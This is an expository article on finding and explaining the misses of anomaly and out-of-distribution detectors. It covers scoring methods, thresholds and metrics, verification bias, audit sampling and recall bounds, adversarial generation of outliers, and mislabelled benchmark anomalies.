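# Error analysis of anomaly detectors: finding what they miss, why they miss it, and how to retrain them

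## Anomaly detectors and the two kinds of error they make

An anomaly detector is a program that searches for inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment among honest ones, a cracked part on a production line, or an intruder's connection to a company network. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality" and dates the first formal definitions to the nineteenth century. Most detectors learn what normal data looks like from a large collection of it, then flag new inputs that depart from the pattern. Researchers who work with neural networks often describe this task as separating in-distribution inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different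 one.

Most anomaly detectors measure how unusual an input is and use that as a stand-in for what the operator cares about, but unusual inputs are not necessarily unwanted. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) gives the example of computer security, where attacks are rare but many rare events are not attacks. A detector can therefore raise a false alarm (a false positive) on a harmless but unusual input, or miss an anomaly that looks ordinary (a false negative).

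### From a score to a flag

A detector first computes an anomaly score for each input, a single number that is higher for more anomalous inputs. It then flags the input if its score is above a threshold. The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks inputs in the right order.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, state that a perfect detector must score every anomaly higher than every normal input. A threshold between the two groups of scores would then make no errors. Real scores overlap, so any threshold misses some anomalies, flags some normal inputs, or both. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs, and raising it does the reverse.

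Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector that derives its score from an image classifier's confidence. Their normal data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and one set of anomalies was SVHN, photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the normal images, ODIN missed 50.9% of the house numbers. Lowering the threshold, with the same network and scores, reduced the misses to 17.0% but raised the share of normal images flagged to 19.6%.

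The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ruff and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where misses do a lot of harm, and fewer in monitoring systems that process a lot of data. Experts told Škvára and colleagues that antivirus vendors can tolerate false alarms on at most about one normal input in 10,000.

*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) describes two practical ways to set the threshold. An engineer can put it at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal data, which holds the false alarm rate to 5% but leaves the miss rate unknown. Or the engineer can put it at the 5th percentile of the scores of anomalies, which catches 95% of them, however many false alarms that produces. The second method needs a representative set of anomalies, which is usually unavailable.

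### Five ways to compute a score

Detectors built without labelled anomalies rely on strong and often unstated assumptions about what anomalies are like, as *SetAD* (2025) points out. These assumptions differ between families of detectors. An anomaly that violates a detector's assumptions gets a low score, so which anomalies a detector misses depends a good deal on its family.

Density models estimate how probable each input is under the normal data and score it by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability density, −log p(x). Dietterich gives an example with pairs of numbers that centre near (2, 2) and tend to rise and fall together. The centre has a surprisal of about 2.2, while the point (3, −2), where one number is above the centre and the other far below it, scores 9.6. This works well with two numbers per input but is much harder with thousands of pixels. In *Deep Anomaly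 Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed that neural density models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and a detector built on such a model would then rank the house numbers as more normal than the photographs.

A second family of detectors measures distance instead of probability. The simplest version scores an input by how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Distances between raw pixels work poorly for images, so engineers usually measure distance between features, the numerical description of an input that a neural network has learned to compute. One common method averages the features of each known class to get a centre μ, estimates how the features spread and vary together (a covariance matrix Σ), and scores a new input with features z by its squared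 Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). The matrix keeps two features that carry the same information from counting twice, but it can't add information that the features lack. Dietterich plots the features of a network trained on six classes of image, and some images from four unseen classes overlap the known classes, so distance can't identify them as anomalies.

If a classifier already exists, its confidence can be used to score anomalies. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The anomaly score is the negative of the largest of these, called the maximum softmax probability. An image classified as a cat with probability 0.98 scores −0.98, while an image whose largest probability is only 0.40 scores −0.40, which is higher and so more anomalous. The method works because classifiers are often less confident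 on unfamiliar inputs, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that deep classifiers tend to make high-confidence predictions on anomalous inputs.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. This score relies on the assumption that an autoencoder trained only on normal data will rebuild normal inputs well and anomalies badly. Bouman and Heskes prove that this assumption can fail. In the linear case, the network keeps the few directions along which normal data varies most and projects every input onto the flat surface they span. This surface extends without limit, and any point on it projects to itself, so its reconstruction error is zero however far it is from the normal data. For example, suppose all normal points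 lie on the line where two coordinates are equal, between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The point (1000, 1000) is far from all of them but still scores zero. Their experiments with non-linear autoencoders showed the same behaviour on tabular data and real images.

The last family learns from labelled anomalies, which turns detection into ordinary two-class classification. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) reports that such detectors perform strongly when labels are abundant and representative, but less well when labels are scarce or cover only the anomalies somebody happened to find, or when what counts as an anomaly changes over time. *RIFT* (2026) states that supervised models tend to learn the known anomaly patterns instead of the boundary of normal behaviour, and so miss new types. Outlier exposure is meant to provide some of the benefit of labels without this weakness,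 by training a detector on examples from outside the normal data that are not the anomalies it will later face.

The list is incomplete. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) also counts isolation methods as a separate family. These methods score an input by how easily random cuts through the data separate it from everything else.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical detector screens 1,000,000 events a day, of which 1,000 are anomalous. It flags 10,000 events, and 800 of those are real anomalies, so it misses 200 anomalies and raises 9,200 false alarms.

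| Illustrative detector, one day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Normal | 9,200 | 989,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of all anomalies that the detector flags, is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of all normal inputs that it flags, is 9,200 / 999,000, or about 0.92%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 800 / 10,000, or 8%. Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, is 99.06%, but it is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9%.

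The illustrative detector has a false positive rate below 1% but a precision of only 8% on the same day because anomalies are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues ran their experiments with one anomaly for every five normal inputs. On that mix, the same detector, with its threshold and both its rates unchanged, would have a precision of about 95%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment unless the proportion of anomalies is similar.

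Recall, precision and the false positive rate are all measured at one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, so lower is better. Guessing gives an FPR95 of about 95%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, since a detector with random scores has to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the anomalies. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 can be calculated from the table above, because both depend on the scores themselves.

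AUROC is the standard metric in research, but it tends to make detectors look better than they would be in use. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.3% and an average FPR95 of 34.9%. At that false positive rate, the illustrative system would raise nearly 350,000 false alarms a day. Škvára and colleagues object that AUROC weights all thresholds equally, though no operator would use most of them. *What Information Matters?* (2026) adds that AUROC can look overly optimistic when anomalies are rare, as they nearly always are in practice.

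The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive. The definitions here treat anomalies as positive. Other papers treat normal inputs as positive, so a "false positive" is an anomaly that passes as normal, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed when the detector correctly accepts 95% of normal inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in the literature, along with papers that don't specify which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies that cite one another while switching between the two. Papers still differ on this, with *OOD-RL-Bench* treating anomalies as positive and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treating normal inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but the illustrative detector's false positive rate is 0.92% under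 one convention and 20% under the other.

### What an average hides

These numbers don't show which 200 anomalies the illustrative detector missed. Suppose the 1,000 anomalies come in ten types of 100 each. The detector might catch 80 of every type, or it might catch all of eight types and none of the other two. Recall is 80% in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds one of the two missed types can use it every day without being detected.

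Measured results look more like the second case. In the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, at the threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet anomalies, 11.4% of the LSUN anomalies and, as noted above, 50.9% of the house numbers. The average is 22%, which is not close to any of the three rates. A second detector, SNGP, had a lower average miss rate of 8% at the same false positive rate, but it missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images, more than three times ODIN's share.

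Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, built a deliberately crude detector to make a similar point about comparisons across many datasets. It scores an input by the fraction of its measurements that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. On a widely used collection of benchmarks, it ranked second of five methods by AUROC, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other four. But it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, however obvious, because each of the anomaly's coordinates is normal on its own.

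### Why misses are hard to study

Error analysis is fairly routine for an ordinary classifier. The classes are known in advance, and a labelled test set contains plenty of examples of each, so every mistake in it can be inspected. Error analysis is harder for an anomaly detector because anomalies are rare and most data is unlabelled. A reviewer who labelled 1,000 randomly chosen events from the illustrative detector would expect to find one anomaly, and the detector's misses are among the 990,000 events that nobody had a reason to look at.

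The variety of anomalies makes the problem worse. Anything that is not normal is by definition an anomaly, so, as Ruff and colleagues argue, labelled anomalies are rarely representative of any "anomaly class". A hundred known misses may come from three causes and give no information about a fourth, and new anomalies may resemble none of the old ones. Škvára and colleagues found that the usual performance measures stop being informative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differ statistically from those it meets later. They call this result disturbing, and it matters as much for error analysis as for model selection, because even a study that correctly explains all of last year's misses can be a poor guide to next year's.

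## Finding the anomalies a detector missed

Most operators review only the events that their detector flags, so they have no record of the anomalies it misses. The illustrative detector's review log contains the 800 anomalies it caught and none of the 200 it missed, so recall calculated from the log alone would be 800 / 800, or 100%. If complaints later reveal 20 of the misses, the calculated recall falls to 800 / 820, or 98%, but true recall is still 80%.

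Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, than patients who test negative. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example of 500 patients screened for cancer with a scan. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%.

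The standard correction applies the cancer rate in each set of biopsies to the whole group it came from. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

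Real studies show gaps at least as large. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalysed a trial of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the trial's 900 patients had a biopsy, and correcting for this lowered the estimated sensitivity from 78.8% to about 29%. Verification bias is also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

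The correction assumes that the test result alone determined who had a biopsy. It also needs biopsies from some patients with normal scans, since otherwise it has nothing to scale up. An operator who never looks at unflagged events likewise has nothing to scale up, and has to get examples of misses from somewhere else before starting any correction or error analysis.

### Labelled test sets

Missed anomalies are easiest to find in a test set where the anomalies are already labelled. An engineer runs the detector on the test set and lists the anomalies that score below the deployment threshold. This takes very little effort, and the engineer can repeat it after every change to the detector.

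A test set contains only the anomalies that somebody thought to include, so it may leave out the kinds a detector misses. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained a Deep SVDD detector on pictures of tops from a collection of clothing images and set its threshold to flag 5% of normal pictures. It caught 92% of boots but only 9% of shirts. A test set whose only anomalies were boots would have made the detector look good and given the engineer few misses to study.

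A test set has the same verification bias as the review log if its labelled anomalies are ones that the same detector flagged in the past. The illustrative detector would catch nearly all of those anomalies again. Test sets also contain wrong labels, so some apparent misses are really normal inputs.

### Random audits of unflagged inputs

In a random audit, experts label a random sample of the unflagged events. Unlike the other sources, this gives every miss the same chance of selection, including misses of types that nobody has seen before and misses that the detector scored as completely ordinary.

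The drawback is that finding misses this way takes many checks. One in 4,950 of the illustrative detector's unflagged events is a miss, so 5,000 random checks find about one on average. About 36% of such audits find none.

A detector may have missed many anomalies even if an audit finds none. If a share p of the unflagged events are misses, the probability that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the share of misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 checks with no misses, the limit is 0.06%, or 594 misses among 990,000 unflagged events. With 800 anomalies caught, the detector's recall could then be as low as 800 / (800 + 594), or 57%. To support a claim of 95% recall, the operator would have to rule out more than 42 misses a day,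 which takes about 70,500 checks with no misses.

Recall is still uncertain when an audit finds only one or two misses. Each miss in a random audit of 5,000 stands for 198 misses in the day's traffic, so the estimate of recall is 100% with no misses found, 80% with one and 67% with two. Cronin and Vickers describe the same instability in medicine. In their cancer example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer, 87% if one does and 100% if none do. They also cite a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no false negatives. They calculate that one false negative would have reduced it to 70%.

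The number of labels needed to estimate a detector's recall depends on how rare anomalies are. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the variance of accuracy and recall estimates made from N labelled events drawn at random from all traffic. An estimate of accuracy A has variance A(1 − A)/N. An estimate of recall R has variance R(1 − R)/(Nα), where α is the share of events that are anomalous. If recall is 80% and one event in 1,000 is anomalous, estimating recall with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64,000 labels. If anomalies were ten times rarer, it would take 640,000.

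### Audits weighted by score

A detector that works at all scores many of its misses not far below the threshold, so auditors can find more misses by checking the unflagged events with the highest scores. For example, the top-scoring 5% of the illustrative detector's unflagged events might contain 120 of its 200 misses.

| Where the illustrative audit makes 5,000 checks | Events | Misses present | Misses found, on average | Misses that each find stands for |
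|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged events | 990,000 | 200 | 1.0 | 198 |
| Top-scoring 5% | 49,500 | 120 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Other 95% | 940,500 | 80 | 0.4 | 188 |

For the same effort, the auditors find about twelve misses instead of one, enough to start comparing them. But they see few deep misses, whose scores lie well inside the range of normal inputs. The 80 misses in the other 95% of events may have quite different causes, which an engineer would not discover by studying only the twelve.

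The twelve misses also can't go straight into a recall figure, since 800 / 812 would give 98.5%. The solution is to sample both groups and scale each count up, as in the correction for verification bias. Auditors divide the unflagged events into groups by score, called strata, and check a random sample from each. If stratum j contains Nⱼ events, and a check of nⱼ of them finds mⱼ misses, then the estimated total number of misses is

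M̂ = Σⱼ Nⱼ × mⱼ / nⱼ,

and the estimated recall is TP / (TP + M̂), where TP is the number of anomalies among the flagged events.

Suppose the auditors make 5,000 checks in each stratum and find 12 misses in the upper one and none in the lower one. M̂ is then 49,500 × 12 / 5,000, or about 119, and estimated recall is 87%. If they also find one miss in the lower stratum, M̂ rises by 188 to 307 and estimated recall falls to 72%. M̂ is unbiased, since over many audits it averages exactly 200, the true number of misses. Recall is a ratio, however, and Marchant and Rubinstein point out that estimates of such ratios are generally biased in small samples, though they converge on the true value as the sample grows.

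Auditors can also give every event its own probability of selection, an approach called importance sampling. A miss then counts in inverse proportion to that probability, so an event with ten times the average chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this with strata. Their estimate of an error rate is

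ε̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σₖ z(xⱼₖ) × pⱼ(xⱼₖ) / qⱼ(xⱼₖ).

Here xⱼₖ is the k-th event that the auditors draw from stratum j, wⱼ is the stratum's share of all events, and z is 1 if the event is an error and 0 if not. pⱼ is the probability of drawing the event uniformly from its stratum, and qⱼ is the probability the auditors used. In an audit of unflagged events, an error is a miss, and M̂ is ε̂ times the number of unflagged events.

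The estimate is unbiased only if every event has some chance of being selected. An audit of only the top-scoring 5% breaks this condition, and reweighting cannot fix that because the sample contains no events from the other 95%.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on ordinary classifiers, mostly using scores such as the classifier's uncertainty to choose what to label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the classifier got wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave a mean squared error about one-ninth that of random sampling. But on a smaller set of digits, importance sampling did better without strata than with them, and on breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

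A detector's misses are a harder case, because the anomaly score is a poor guide to deep misses. With 5,000 checks, a random audit of the illustrative detector estimates the number of misses with a standard error of about 199. The best division of those checks between the two strata reduces this only to about 157, and it puts 78% of the checks in the lower stratum. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 misses there, each of which is hard to find and has a large effect on the estimate. Auditors should therefore check mostly high scores to find examples, but mostly low scores to measure recall. The best division also depends on the rate of misses in each stratum, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro note that auditors rarely know such quantities before they have labelled a lot of data.

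Cheaper labels would help with both aims. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a machine learning model to guide the sampling of a platform's content and a large language model to label the sample. The system produces daily estimates, with confidence intervals, of how much content breaks the rules. But an automatic labeller has to be very accurate to measure rare misses. If it wrongly labelled one normal event in 1,000 as an anomaly, a random audit of 5,000 of the illustrative detector's unflagged events would wrongly count about five normal events as misses for every real miss it found.

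### Estimating recall without labelling the traffic

Recall can be estimated without labelling any of the traffic. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses two samples of equal size. The clean sample contains only normal inputs. The other sample, which could be ordinary traffic, is an unlabelled mixture of normal inputs and anomalies in which the share of anomalies, α, is known.

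Let F₀(x), Fₘ(x) and Fₐ(x) be the shares of normal inputs, mixed inputs and anomalies that score x or less. The mixture consists of normal inputs and anomalies in the proportions 1 − α and α, so

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x), and therefore Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)] / α.

At the threshold, Fₐ is the share of anomalies that the detector misses. The example detector flags 10,000 of a million events. If it flags 0.921% of a clean sample, normal events should account for about 9,200 of those flags and anomalies for the other 800 or so. With 1,000 anomalies in the traffic, recall is about 80%.

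This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the detector had flagged 0.94% of the clean sample, normal events would account for about 9,391 flags, leaving 609 anomalies and a recall of 61%. Because the formula divides by α, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the false positive rate moves estimated recall by 19 points.

Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough. Their method chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed anomalies is no more than a target q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true recall at that threshold is at least 1 − q − ε, provided that each of the two samples contains n inputs, where

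n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)².

Because of the last factor, the required size grows roughly as 1/α² when anomalies are rare. With δ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives the following sizes.

| Share of anomalies in the mixture (α) | Inputs required in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

The example system, in which one event in 1,000 is an anomaly, would take more than nine years to collect the mixed sample at a million events a day. It would also need 3.5 billion events known to be normal.

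Ye and colleagues restate the bound in an appendix as the number of examples needed to estimate Fₐ to within ε, but do not mention that the mixed sample is unlabelled. Their own method uses labelled validation data, so readers could easily mistake the formula for the amount of labelled data required. Far fewer examples are needed when they are labelled. Both papers start from Massart's inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. Applied directly to labelled anomalies, it requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) of them, or about 740 for the same values of δ and ε. If 0.1% of traffic is anomalous, about 740,000 events contain that many. With labels, the number of events needed grows with 1/α instead of 1/α².

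The bound also overestimates how much data is needed, and Liu and colleagues describe it as fairly loose. In one test on synthetic data with 1% anomalies, they used 10,000 inputs in each sample, aimed for 98% recall, and averaged 93%. The theorem would have required 6.4 million inputs per sample to guarantee the recall that 95 of their 100 runs achieved.

The method's assumptions about the anomalies can be hard to satisfy. Operators rarely know α. An upper bound is enough if the detector tends to score anomalies higher than normal inputs, but overestimating α lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the false positive rate rose by 1 to 34 points. Future anomalies must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, which Liu and colleagues say rules out settings with an adversary. Even when all the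 assumptions hold, the method estimates how many anomalies the detector misses but doesn't identify them, so engineers can't examine them.

### Complaints and delayed outcomes

Some misses come to light without an audit, such as when a customer disputes a payment, a part that passed inspection breaks, or a patient with a normal scan falls ill. These reports take the operator little effort to collect and tend to involve misses that did harm. They can also include deep misses, which the detector scored as clearly normal, because a customer's decision to dispute a payment doesn't depend on that score.

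Anomalies that nobody notices never appear in this source, and others appear months late, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an event was normal. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives a medical example from PIOPED, a study that compared a lung scan for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) with angiography, a more definitive test. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. The researchers followed up the other 74 and counted them as free of embolism if no sign of one appeared. A scan that missed an embolism would therefore have been counted as a true negative if the embolism caused no further trouble.

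Reweighting doesn't work here because nobody knows the probability that a given miss leads to a complaint. If customers notice large frauds more often than small ones, large frauds will be overrepresented among complaints by an unknown amount. Complaints do give an upper bound on recall. If 60 of the illustrative detector's misses lead to confirmed complaints, its recall is at most 800 / 860, or 93%.

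### Disagreement with a second detector

A second detector can pick out unflagged events worth checking. Suppose it also flags 10,000 of the illustrative system's events a day, and catches 600 of the 800 anomalies that the first detector caught and 100 of the 200 that it missed. If 9,000 of its flags are on events the first detector didn't flag, reviewers who check all 9,000 will find 100 misses, or one in every 90 checks, compared with one in 4,950 for a random audit. Unlike an audit of high scores, this method can find deep misses, because the second detector scores events differently.

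It can't find the other 100, which both detectors missed. Assuming that the two detectors make their errors independently leads to an underestimate of the first detector's misses, because an anomaly that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. The underestimate grows as the detectors become more alike. Here, the second detector caught 600 of the 800 anomalies that the first one caught, or 75%. If the errors were independent, it should also catch 75% of the first detector's misses, so the 100 it found would imply about 133 misses in total and a recall of 86%. The first detector actually missed 200 anomalies, and its recall is 80%.

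### Searching for inputs that the detector misses

Test sets, audits, complaints and second detectors can reveal only anomalies that have already occurred or that somebody has collected. An engineer can also create new anomalies and see which ones the detector misses. People who test text classifiers often write such inputs by hand, as functional tests. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for anomalous images that a detector misses, using a method called Evaluation via Generation that needs only the detector's scores.

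The first step is to define a variation model, which is the set of anomalies that the search may consider. A generator g turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image, and the variation model is everything that g can produce. Yoon and colleagues built three of them from test sets of anomalies such as the SVHN house numbers:

- The affine model takes an existing image and uses five numbers to rotate, shift, scale and shear it.
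- The colour model takes an existing image and uses four numbers to change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- The GAN model creates new images from 64 numbers, using StyleGAN2, an image generator that Yoon and colleagues trained on the anomalies.

A rotated or recoloured house number is still a house number, so a detector trained on CIFAR-10 photographs should still flag it.

The next step is to define an adversarial distribution over the codes, which gives a high probability to images that the detector scores as normal:

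p(z) = exp(−f(g(z)) / T) / Z.

Here f is the anomaly score, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one, and T is a setting called the temperature. Yoon and colleagues rescaled each detector's scores to have a standard deviation of one on normal data and set T to 1. An image that scores two standard deviations lower than another is then about seven times as probable. As T approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the images with the lowest score.

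The last step is to draw samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from one code and proposes a small random change. If the new image has a lower anomaly score, the algorithm accepts the change. If the score is higher, it accepts the change with probability exp(−increase / T) and otherwise keeps the old code. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a region where every small step raises the score and find lower scores elsewhere. In a comparison by Yoon and colleagues, a method that only moved to lower scores got stuck in such regions. They ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each detector and kept the lowest-scoring image from each search.

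They first tried the method on two density models and a plain autoencoder. Earlier research had shown that all three accept very simple images as normal, and as expected, the search found blurry images of nearly uniform colour. They then tested eleven detectors that all have an AUROC above 93% on the standard test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Detector | Basis of its score | Original house numbers | Affine | Colour | GAN |
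|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Distance between features learned without class labels | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | Confidence of a classifier trained with auxiliary outliers | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance between a classifier's features | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| Normalized autoencoder (NAE) | Reconstruction error | 93.5% | 75.5% | 70.4% | 0.5% |

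CSI, OE and Mahalanobis distance have AUROCs within half a point of one another on the original house numbers, but CSI and Mahalanobis distance are 72 points apart on the worst images from the GAN model. NAE's AUROC of 0.5% means it scored nearly all the generated house numbers as more normal than nearly all the real CIFAR-10 photographs.

The images were more useful for error analysis than the AUROC figures because they showed patterns that an engineer can check against the training data. Mahalanobis distance confidently accepted images with a pink or cyan tint. When the anomalies were photographs of faces, a detector called SSD consistently accepted pictures of blond white women, and another called ACET accepted faces with a particular expression.

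Training against one kind of manipulation did not protect detectors against others. Three of the eleven detectors had been trained to resist tiny changes to pixels, and all three did much worse on rotated and shifted images. One of them, GOOD, fell from 94.3% to 56.5%. CSI held up well against the affine and colour changes, and Yoon and colleagues suggest this is because its training used similar transformations.

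They also tested whether images that fooled one detector would fool another. Detectors of similar design tended to share failures, as did four that use a classifier's confidence, including OE, and two that use features learned without class labels, CSI and SSD. OE and CSI, which work differently, each caught the images that fooled the other most. Images that the search had found for other detectors also fooled NAE and Mahalanobis distance. An operator who wants a second detector to uncover misses should therefore choose one of a different design, though it may still miss some of the same anomalies.

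### Do worst cases resemble ordinary misses?

Evaluation via Generation measures how badly a detector can fail, but not how often it fails, because each generated image is the most successful of 2,000 attempts to fool the detector. OE's AUROC was 99.7% on the original images of house numbers and 62.0% on the generated ones, so the lower figure doesn't mean that OE misses a large share of the house numbers it would normally encounter. Estimates of recall should never include generated images.

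The worst case matters more when an attacker produces the anomalies. An attacker who can submit many inputs and observe the scores can run the same search, and will then use the inputs that the detector misses, however rare they are in ordinary traffic. A crack in a machine part doesn't adapt to the detector, so a miss that requires an unusual combination of colours may never occur on a production line.

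A second measure from Yoon and colleagues gives some idea of how ordinary and generated failures are related. They took each detector's most normal-looking anomaly and counted how many of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs scored as even more normal. For Mahalanobis distance, the count was 69 with the original house numbers and 2 with the generated ones, so the original test set already contained at least one very severe miss, and the search made an existing problem worse. For a detector called CEDA, the count was 3,348 with the original house numbers and zero with the generated ones, so the search exposed a failure far more severe than anything in the original test set.

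If ordinary anomalies already show signs of the failure, an engineer has good reason to treat the generated images as exaggerated versions of real misses. If they don't, a pattern in the generated images is only a hypothesis about real misses. The engineer can test it by collecting real anomalies with the suspicious attribute, such as a pink tint, and comparing the detector's recall on them with its recall on other real anomalies. If recall is the same, the pattern may still matter for security, but it doesn't explain the misses the detector makes in ordinary use.

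The search also stays close to the anomalies it starts from. A generator trained on house numbers produces more house numbers, so searching them cannot reveal that the detector also misses handwriting or X-rays. Only a random audit can find those misses, at a rate of about one per 5,000 checks.

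## Separating wrong labels, wrong thresholds and wrong scores

Audits, complaints and test sets leave an operator with a pile of recorded misses. Some of these are not misses at all, and others need only a lower threshold, so engineers should sort the pile before looking for patterns in it. They can ask four questions about each record, in this order:

1. Is the label right? If the input is really normal, the detector was right not to flag it.
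2. Was the detector meant to catch this anomaly? If not, some other part of the system should deal with it.
3. Would an affordable threshold catch it? If so, the score is good enough and the threshold is too high.
4. If not, the score itself is wrong. What would have to change in the detector?

The label check comes first because a wrong label looks just like a serious detector failure. A normal input mislabelled as an anomaly usually gets a normal score, so an engineer who skips this check will count it among the detector's worst misses. If the engineer then retrains on it, the detector will learn to flag normal inputs.

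Suppose the illustrative detector's operator has recorded 200 misses over several months. (These are not the 200 anomalies that the detector misses in a single day.) Sorting them might give this breakdown.

| Illustrative result | Records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 24 | Correct the label and return the input to the normal data |
| Anomaly outside the detector's task | 0 | Pass it to the part of the system responsible for it |
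| Near-threshold miss | 46 | Lower the threshold and accept more false alarms |
| Deep miss | 130 | Change the score, the features or the training data |

Without the label check, most of the 24 normal inputs would have counted as deep misses and made up as much as 16% of them.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are common even in published test sets. Many benchmarks for OOD detection take their normal data from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and their anomalies from other collections. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the most common sets of anomalies. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, and left out unclear cases.

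| Set of supposed anomalies | What it contains | Share that was in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes and environments | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images chosen because a classifier was confident about them | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied images that human labellers judged to be anomalies | 4.9% |
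| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

In some cases a whole class overlapped. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. In others the overlap was incidental, such as when a picture of a striped texture showed a zebra.

These labeling errors penalize better detectors. One photograph labeled as an anomaly showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, but it also had oranges in the background, and orange is a class. A strong classifier recognized the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker one predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct detection.

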